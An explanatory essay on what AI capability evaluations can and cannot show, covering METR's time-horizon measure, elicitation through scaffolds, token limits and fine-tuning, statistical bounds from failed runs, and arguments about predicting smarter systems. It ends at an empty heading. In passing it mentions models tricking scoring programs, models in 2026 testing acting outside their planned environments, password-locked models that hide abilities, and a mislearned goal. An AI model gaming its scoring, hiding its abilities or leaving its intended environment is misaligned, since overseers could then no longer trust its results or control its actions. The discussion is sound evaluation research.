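# The limits of capability evaluations in anticipating more capable AI systems

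## What does a capability evaluation tell us?

A capability evaluation tests whether, or how well, an AI model can do a kind of task. Developers train a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on vast amounts of text and then on examples and feedback. They don't program in its abilities one by one, so they find out what it can do mostly by trying it. "Capability" means what the model can do at its best, with good instructions, suitable tools and full effort. This can differ from what it tends to do. For example, a model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it.

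Evaluation results can affect which safeguards a developer applies to a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes the safety frameworks that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published. Each framework lists in advance some abilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, and evaluations are the main evidence on whether a model has reached it. Developers therefore use test results to infer what other people could do with the model and what its successors will be able to do. Researchers disagree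 about how far that inference holds.

### A test made of software tasks

METR, a research nonprofit, runs one of the best-known evaluations. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another task, which takes just under an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of about thirty.

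In the first version of Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a task in the main part of the suite consists of written instructions, some starter files and a program that scores the answer. If the score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the testers set a pass mark so that every attempt counts as a success or a failure. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like this suite, is called a benchmark. METR keeps most of the tasks private because a model that had seen the answers in training could pass without being able to do the work.

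To measure how long each task takes, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, a kind of average that suits quantities differing by multiples. The later version of the suite has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of them, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate.

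Testers also have to prepare the model. A language model only produces text, so they place it in a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, read the results and continue working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They then run every task in a larger set six times, limiting the time and amount of text for each run. Afterwards, they check whether the model tricked the scoring program and whether the text limit was high enough.

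Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. It involves prompts and tools, and can include more computing time or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score the testers obtained and the best score the same model could reach. Testers cannot calculate this gap from their results because they do not know the best score.

### From a score to a judgement of risk

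A pass rate on programming tasks does not by itself show whether a model is dangerous. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out four steps for getting from such a result to a conclusion about risk. For a developer worried that a model could carry out AI research without people, one of the risks that companies commonly test for, the steps might be as follows.

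1. Name the risk in a form that someone could measure. Here it could be the share of month-long research projects that the model would finish alone.
2. Build a proxy task, a safe or cheap task that stands in for the one that matters. Timing people on hundreds of month-long projects would cost too much, so the developer settles for software tasks that last minutes or hours.
3. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy.
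4. Extrapolate from the proxy to the risk, and compare the estimate with the threshold.

Much depends on the fourth step. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. The model will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but the problems attackers work on don't come from it. The score can therefore understate or overstate what the model can do in real settings. It understates the model's ability if those settings allow approaches that the testers never tried. Kwa and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on "messier" ones, which had more of the awkward features of real work.

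Sources also disagree about whether a capability evaluation gives an upper or a lower bound on what a model can do. Redwood Research defines it as yielding an upper bound, a level that the model will not exceed in a particular setting. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods cannot supply one. A success proves that the model can do at least this much, which is a lower bound, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. Redwood Research's position is close to theirs, though, because it treats the upper bound as something a developer has to argue for and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". In practice, a developer alarmed by a success needs to check only that the success was genuine, but one reassured by a failure also has to show that the elicitation came close to the model's best performance, and the conditions for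 that are demanding.

### Three ways a result can be outrun

If a model fails every eight-hour task, its developer may conclude that it is too weak to do research alone. Later events can make that conclusion wrong in three ways, and evidence that helps rule out one does little to rule out the others.

The same model may do better when testers put in more effort. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws of a certain type. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several. A developer therefore needs evidence of whether the testers had at least the skill, tools and time of the people they were standing in for, and whether scores were still climbing when testing stopped. This evidence becomes outdated as outsiders invent better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood Research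 proposes repeating the test as methods improve. That works while the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result, but the developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it.

The next model may be more capable than today's, and testing today's model more thoroughly cannot settle whether it will be, because the next model does not exist yet. The change between generations can be very large. In METR's test, the typical task within a model's reach went from one that takes a human about two seconds, for GPT-2 in 2019, to one that takes 110 minutes, for o3 in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the advance continues. The relevant evidence is a trend across many models, with some reason to expect it to hold. Another possible source of evidence is a precursor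 capability, a weaker ability that should appear before the dangerous one and so give warning. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that precursors are dependable. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor before the next test is run, or the two may appear together.

A system may also do something the testers never thought to test. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genetic data, that notices biological threats people have missed. Even a carefully obtained score on a software benchmark gives no evidence about that ability. The evidence has to come from a wider search, through expert analysis of how harm could come about, open-ended probing of the model, and records of what people manage to do with earlier models once they are in use. These methods don't produce a percentage, and they can't show that the search was complete.

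### The time horizon

METR condenses a model's results into one figure, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. It comes from a curve that links the length of a task to the chance of success:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the horizon, and the slope b determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half, which is how the horizon is defined. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by exp(b). The testers know t and the outcome of each run, and they fit h and b to match the outcomes as closely as possible.

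For a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.8, a one-hour task gives log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.6)), or about 83%. For a sixteen-hour task, the difference is −2 and P is about 17%. The model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and twelve minutes. With a slope of 0.6, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives as the average on its original suite, that length drops to 48 minutes, so a model with a four-hour horizon may fail a fifth of the tasks that take a person 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

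The same curve can be extrapolated to a month-long project, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 working hours. It gives a success rate of 1.3% with the slope of 0.8 and 3.8% with the slope of 0.6, so a modest change in the slope roughly triples the estimate. Neither estimate can be checked against the suite's data, because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours and METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

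The figure stands for the amount of human labour an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, as METR (2026) explains in a January note on the measure's limitations. People often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended, but the AI is usually much faster than a human. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ widely.

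The figure is also rough. According to METR's March analysis of its own method (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes the figure uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The effect of such choices has grown as fewer tasks remain that the best models cannot do. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

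### What fifty failures prove

Developers often want to report that a model cannot do something, and statistics can put an upper bound on its success rate. Suppose the model fails all of 50 independent attempts at tasks of one kind. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 50 straight failures would be (1 − p)^50, which is 5% when p is about 5.8% and smaller for any higher p. The testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 6%.

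The 95% bound applies only to the tested model, in the tested setup, on tasks from the same pool. It does not cover the same model with a better scaffold, a successor model, or an ability that nobody tested. More trials of the same kind would tighten the bound but would not extend it to these cases.

Even where it applies, the calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if METR's runs were independent, all the runs of a given model on a given task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. Fifty failures from five runs on each of ten tasks are therefore weaker evidence than failures on fifty different tasks. If repeated runs always had the same outcome, the testers would in effect have only ten trials, and the bound would rise from 6% to 26%.

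Even a low success rate may also matter. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 60% chance of failing 50 in a row, which would make it look incapable. But someone who can make 500 independent attempts with it, and can tell when one has worked, has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

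## Can anyone predict what a more capable system will do?

Developers can test an existing model by running it repeatedly and counting its failures, but they can only predict how a model that does not exist yet will behave. According to a well-known argument, people cannot predict what something more intelligent than themselves will do. Science-fiction writers met this problem early. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes writers who extrapolated technology carefully and increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their extrapolations soon led to minds greater than human ones. Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, had met the problem himself when an editor rejected his story about such a mind, saying that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

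### The argument from Deep Blue

The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, makes the argument using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose that a weaker player could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. In a game of their own, that player could work out at each turn what Deep Blue would do and make the same move.
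3. Someone who always makes Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. That contradicts the assumption that the player is weaker, so the player cannot predict every move.

This conclusion is called Vinge's principle. The entry *Vinge's Principle* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play. It doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, for example, because an ordinary adult can learn to play perfectly, so a cleverer opponent has no better move to surprise them with.

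The second step also assumes that the player predicts unaided and within the time of a game. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program line by line with pencil and paper and arrive at its exact moves. That is true, although, as the reader conceded, it would take far too long to be practical. The player has no faster method, but engineers can run the program on a computer. In an evaluation, they likewise run the model and see what it does on the test tasks, so they don't have to predict it. They cannot do this for a model that nobody has built or a situation that nobody thought to set up.

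Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, and the pencil-and-paper reply is weaker for the second. A "weakly superhuman" mind would be like a human one but much faster, so a person with enough time could presumably follow its reasoning. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in more than speed, as a human mind differs from a dog's. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Someone who worked through a strongly superhuman program by hand might get the right move without understanding why it was right.

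The argument still allows the weaker player to predict many of the moves, such as an obvious recapture. But someone who guessed each move with 90% accuracy would have only a 1.5% chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right, if the guesses were independent. Unpredictability also doesn't prove that a system is intelligent. Yudkowsky points out that an AI may be less competent than people overall and still surprise them because it searches among options they find hard to handle.

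### A proof and what it assumes

Yampolskiy (2019) presents the same reasoning as a formal impossibility result in *Unpredictability of AI*. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

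The proof assumes that intelligence is a single scale and that anyone who can reproduce a system's decisions is as intelligent as the system. If speed counts as part of intelligence, a person with pencil and paper can reproduce the decisions and still be far less intelligent, so the proof's contradiction disappears. The proof also applies only to a system that outperforms every person, so it has little bearing on a model that is better than people at some things. It rules out only perfect prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical methods can still do better than chance.

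Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This follows only if nobody can be sure a system is safe without predicting its individual decisions, and ordinary software is a counterexample. In an essay on what they call the prediction problem, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program is safe to run. A program could carry out an arbitrary computation and do harm if the computation finishes, and no procedure can tell in all cases whether a computation will finish. For the same reason, no procedure can tell in all cases whether a program will behave like a calculator. Engineers build reliable calculators anyway, because they need to check only the designs they use. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI is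 harder, since a highly intelligent system could probably carry out any computation, and they put the burden of proof on whoever says that such a system is safe.

In an argument of their own, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an intelligent system cannot know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If people had a simple method for predicting whether the system would do harm, the system could apply the method to itself and know its decision in advance. They conclude that no such method exists. The first premise rests on intuition, as they admit, and the argument works only if the method has to be simpler than the system. They allow that an outside observer who knew enough about a person's brain might predict what that person will choose for dinner.

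### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

Vinge's principle is compatible with Vingean uncertainty, which means being unable to predict a smarter agent's moves while being fairly sure of the outcome. Deep Blue's programmers did not know where it would move next, but they knew that it would try to win. As a chess program gets stronger, its moves become harder to predict, but we can be more confident that it will win.

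A thought experiment shows that an amateur's confidence that Deep Blue will win depends on knowing that it chooses its moves to win and is good at it. Suppose the amateur assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make in a given position, and a second program picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The amateur's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs. Yet the amateur should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the imitation, which will sooner or later make one of the bad moves the amateur thought unlikely. A surprising move by the imitation is probably a blunder, whereas a surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one whose point the amateur has missed.

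Chess players put numbers on such forecasts with Elo ratings. The mathematics magazine Plus gives the usual formula, which can be written in terms of one player's lead:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's lead in rating points and E is the expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players have d = 0 and E = 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives E = 1/(1 + 10^(−1)) = 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives E = 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91% wins and 9% losses, or 82% wins and 18% draws.

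The Elo formula for chess ratings doesn't use any information about the moves. A player's rating rises when they score better than expected and falls when they score worse, so someone who knew nothing about chess could keep the ratings and forecast the results. METR's time-horizon curve has the same mathematical form, with tasks in place of opponents. For a model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, a task that takes a person about 33 minutes is like an opponent rated 400 points lower, so the model should succeed 91% of the time.

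Forecasts of this kind still have to be checked against results. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), published by FIDE, the international chess federation, cites an analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 in which results did not follow the official table of probabilities. FIDE compressed the whole rating scale in March 2024 to make the results and the table match. At very large rating gaps, the predicted score is partly a convention. According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), a top player's win now counts as fully expected when the gap is more than 735 points, although the formula would give about 98.6%.

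A rating also requires a record of games, so a developer can only guess the rating of a model that has not been built from the trend among earlier models. And the forecaster has to know what the player is trying to do. That is easy in chess, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it is easy for trained AI systems. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. Its makers assume that it has learned to solve labyrinths. When it is released into the world with a supply of red paint, it starts painting the ground red, because it has actually learned to prefer red ground. Its makers' forecast would have been no better if the robot had been more capable.

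### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the open world

The argument so far concerns which move an agent will make, but evaluators usually want to know which moves it could make. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do there. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the pieces over.

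How far people can contain an agent therefore depends on the domain. The entry *Rich domain* calls a domain rich to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregularly arranged for people to find all the best strategies, and that people can't easily use what they know of its workings to rule out particular events or achievements.

Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. Players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and the rules exclude everything else. Chess has far too many possible games to search, but its rules still firmly limit what can happen. A rook can't move diagonally, for example, and a player can gain a third bishop only by promoting a pawn. Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, therefore counts chess as not rich if the board and its rules make up the whole universe. Either game becomes rich when people play it in a room, because a player can then also act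 on the opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win at chess that no chess book covers, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referees and switching pieces while nobody is looking.

An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that people don't and can use them in strategies that people would not recognise as successful even if they saw them beforehand. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the 10th century predicting how a person in the 20th century might cool a house. They might suggest building it somewhere colder, or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, and even if they saw the exact blueprint, they would not expect the machine to work, because they would not know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure or that electricity can drive a compressor.

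Whether advanced AI would stand in this relation to people is debatable, and the answer may differ by subject. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and past discoveries about how to exploit it have often been surprising, so there may be more to find. Chemistry looks more settled. Chemists know its rules precisely and understand the physics behind them, which is a good reason to think that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. But people in the 10th century would have been wrong to use their knowledge of nature to set limits on what people in the 20th could do, and people today may be making the same mistake.

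### Scoring results and looking for steps

Testers who score results don't need to list the strategies that could produce them. In METR's task of speeding up a trading tool, for example, they can measure the speed of the finished program, so a method none of them would have thought of counts as much as a familiar one. This works as long as they can recognise a good result, which becomes harder when the work is beyond the graders' own abilities.

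Testers often cannot safely or cheaply let a model produce the result that matters. They may instead break the task into the steps a human expert would take and test each one. Success on every step suggests that the model could do the whole task, though it might still fail to combine the steps. Failure is harder to interpret because the model might have another way to reach the result. For example, a 10th-century examiner might test whether a modern household can keep its living room cool by asking it to find a colder site and divert a stream. The household could fail both tests and still cool the room with air conditioning.

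Testing a model on a fixed list of steps is least informative in domains with many routes to success. A list of steps for tic-tac-toe can be complete, so a player who fails at all of them cannot win. Nobody can list every way to get into a computer network or persuade a stranger, so a model that fails at the listed ways might still succeed by another. Testers can reduce this problem by scoring a larger part of the result in a safe setting, such as control of a practice network, and letting the model choose how to get there.

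Neither kind of test covers goals that nobody assigned to the system. A chess rating, for example, is based only on game results, so it can't show whether a player would bribe a referee or how good they would be at it. In mid-2026, models being tested at several AI developers acted outside the environments their testers had planned for. Nobody could have predicted this from the models' scores on their assigned tasks, however accurate those scores were.

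### What no intelligence could do

Few people who write on the subject believe that an agent could do absolutely anything. If one could, there would be no point in testing for limits. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to say that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with a dominant AI, and who proposed starting with what the laws of physics exclude. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that the values of the people who build a superintelligence would be a guide to what it does. This depends on the builders giving it the values they intend, which they fail to do in the example of the robot and the red paint.

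*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos also limits prediction. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a forecast soon becomes worthless unless it starts from perfect measurements. Weather simulations, for example, do well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

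More intelligence or better instruments extend forecasts surprisingly little. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements ten times as precise would extend the useful forecast by 6.6 days, and measurements a million times as precise would extend it by about 40. Quantum uncertainty eventually stops the measurements from improving. Heninger and Johnson infer that a superintelligence would not be much better than people at some tasks, and they think some aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in the same way. If so, it would be harder for an AI to manipulate a person precisely over a long period.

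This gives evaluators an upper bound that holds for every future model, which they can rarely get from a test. But it covers few of the abilities that worry them. Heninger and Johnson say that the overall statistics of simpler chaotic systems remain predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. Many dangerous tasks also don't require a long forecast. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather, because it repeatedly measures the temperature and responds. Likewise, an AI could watch how someone reacted and adjust its next message without predicting the whole conversation. And finding a flaw in software means understanding a system that engineers designed to behave the same way every time.

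### Systems that are smarter only in places

Deep Blue could beat nearly everyone at chess but was useless at everything else. Today's models are good at many things, but unevenly. For example, among METR tasks that take people about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 reliably completed some and reliably failed others. In a comment on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, one reader objected that the page seems to switch between focusing on extremely powerful agents and placing most of the key difficulties at intermediate levels, where AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

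Vinge's principle has to apply to such a system one domain at a time. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system, but with an uneven model that difference varies by domain. A security expert may foresee everything the model does on one part of a problem and be baffled by the next part. Some of its moves are therefore easier to predict than those of a uniformly superior agent.

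An amateur who cannot follow Deep Blue's moves can still be sure of losing, because a lead in chess rating carries over from one game to the next. A model's results are harder to predict, because its lead over people in one kind of work may not carry over to a task that mixes several kinds. It might find a flaw in a program that its testers had overlooked and then lose track of its plan. The testers would record a failure, even though the model had got past the step they thought was hardest. A modest improvement in planning could then turn the failure into a success, and the pass rate alone would not show them how close the model had come.

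## Does failing a test show that a model lacks a capability?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that passing a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but that a failure may only reflect the testers' effort. Their argument assumes that nobody has a principled way to check whether testers have reached a model's best performance. The same model might succeed after further training, in a different scaffold, or when people find a new way to use it, so a failure alone is not strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

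A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the testers were more likely to bring out the ability if it was there. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the testers would bring out an existing ability 80% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 17%. If they would bring it out only 20% of the time, a failure lowers it only to about 44%. The developer doesn't know whether the testers' true success rate is closer to 80% or 20%.

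Testing the parts of a task separately can still miss a capability, because models can learn from examples and feedback while they work. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every part might look safe but still pick up the missing skills while doing the whole task.

Barnett and Thiergart treat existing and future models differently. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, often assumes that a model can't do harm with an ability it never showed in tests. They think testers could in principle justify this assumption for human misuse of an existing model, because only the abilities that people can bring out matter in that case. They don't think current evaluations come close to justifying it. For future models, a safety case has to rely on precursor abilities to give warning, and more effort on today's model can't justify that reliance. A better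 elicitation method could even bring out the precursor and the dangerous ability together.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

By 2023, researchers had published many ways of improving a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted them into five kinds: giving the model tools, changing its prompts, building scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller amount of material. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain":

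CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the amount needed to train a model that performs as well without the improvement. Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power. The gain was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training. Asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and required no training, though each answer took about ten times as much computing power to produce.

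Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5. They took their figures from other people's experiments and were not highly confident in any single figure. The gains were also often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. Developers have since built several of these methods into their models, which now routinely reason step by step and use tools, so testers should not expect the same gains from a model released in 2026.

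Recent measurements of how much a scaffold adds vary considerably. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold scored 28 percentage points above the worst. That gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, so the gap doesn't come only from how the scaffolds organised the work. Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made a planning scaffold more helpful.

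In coding, the scaffold's average effect looks much smaller. Claude Opus 4.5 did score 45.9% on a software benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a commercial one, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold). But scores also change when testers run the same setup twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of three models on 642 coding tasks, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the choice of task.

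Scaffolds had larger effects on some individual models than these averages suggest. Liu and Han found that the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one model, but 14 points higher than one of them with another model. A developer who wants a model's best score should therefore try several scaffolds, even if none is better in general.

It is also unclear whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o's scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The narrower range suggests that scaffolds matter less for more capable models, although it combines scores from two models. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but found that the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most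 on the harder questions.

### A new ability or a more frequent success?

A better scaffold can raise a score by helping the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes, or by enabling it to solve tasks it had never solved. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separated these effects by running each task many times. They had an AI coding agent repeatedly rewrite a scaffold and keep the changes that worked. On a set of legal questions, the success rate on a single attempt rose by 25 percentage points, but the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts rose by only 3. Testers using the original scaffold would therefore have missed much of the model's ability if they had made one attempt per question, but found nearly all of it if they had made 64.

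But many attempts don't help if they all fail for the same reason. One question in another of their tests required finding out who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used its second search to repeat the question, so in 128 attempts the model never reached the page about the producer. The improved scaffold instead searched for a name that had come up in the first search, and it reached the page 125 times and the model answered correctly 122 times. The calculation that gives an upper bound of 6% after 50 straight failures would give 2.3% after 128, yet the same model succeeded 95% of the time with a better search.

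### Longer runs and more attempts

Testers also have to decide how long a model may work, and they usually set the limit in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much capability tests miss because of these limits. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, let each model summarise its earlier work when it ran short of memory, and allowed it to submit up to 999 answers. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token limit.

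| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

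The small gains have different explanations. On SWE-Bench Pro, the limit less than doubled, and the usual limit was already high. HealthBench's limit rose more than 600-fold but scores hardly changed, so short runs were not what limited the models' scores there. The starting limit makes a large difference. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it rests on only twelve problems.

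Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. This fairly measures what someone could achieve if they can easily check answers, for example by running a program. It overstates the benefit to a patient who receives several pieces of medical advice and can't tell which is right. Scores fell on most of the benchmarks when only a model's first or last answer counted.

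In cybersecurity tests, models keep solving more tasks as their token limit rises, even into the tens of millions. AISI and the security company Irregular tested recent models on private sets of hacking exercises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Older models levelled off sooner, so a limit that was adequate for them would understate what newer models can do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same steady rise on two simulated networks, with no levelling off in the range tested.

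A fixed token limit distorts results most for the longest tasks. AISI estimates that an AI uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A model may therefore fail long tasks because it runs out of tokens, and testers may conclude that it can't do them. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

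A model that runs out of tokens might still have failed with more, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model reached its token limit in 81% of its failed attempts on a set of security tasks. A much higher limit made almost no difference, and the model seemed to have been using its tokens unproductively. To find out whether more tokens would help, testers have to raise the limit and see whether the score goes up. If it is still rising when they stop, their result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

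### What a little training can bring out

Prompts and longer runs leave the model itself unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adjusts its parameters, the numbers set during training. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to show certain abilities only when they received a password, then compared methods of bringing those abilities out without it. The abilities were known to be there, so any failure was a failure of elicitation. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few solved examples worked moderately well, and directly adjusting its internal signals as it ran was ineffective.

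An outsider with little money could fine-tune a model enough to unlock much of its performance. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Large models have billions of parameters. *Bits That Count* reports that, in many cases, the information in a single training example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance.

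One objection to fine-tuning as a test is that it may teach the model something new. This objection is weaker when a small amount of fine-tuning is enough. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can behave identically, both failing at first and improving with training. But training has to supply only a little information to bring out an existing ability, and more to teach a new one. A developer making a decision about misuse may not need to know which of these happened, because if a few hours of training produce a dangerous ability, attackers can have it either way.

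In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved a freely available model with a computing budget equivalent to running one high-end AI chip for eight hours. They used repeated attempts, better prompts, changes to the model's scaffold, or training on its own successful answers, without help from a stronger model. Its score on a set of security puzzles for secondary-school students rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score. Security work suits this approach because an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has succeeded.

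### When a failure is reassuring

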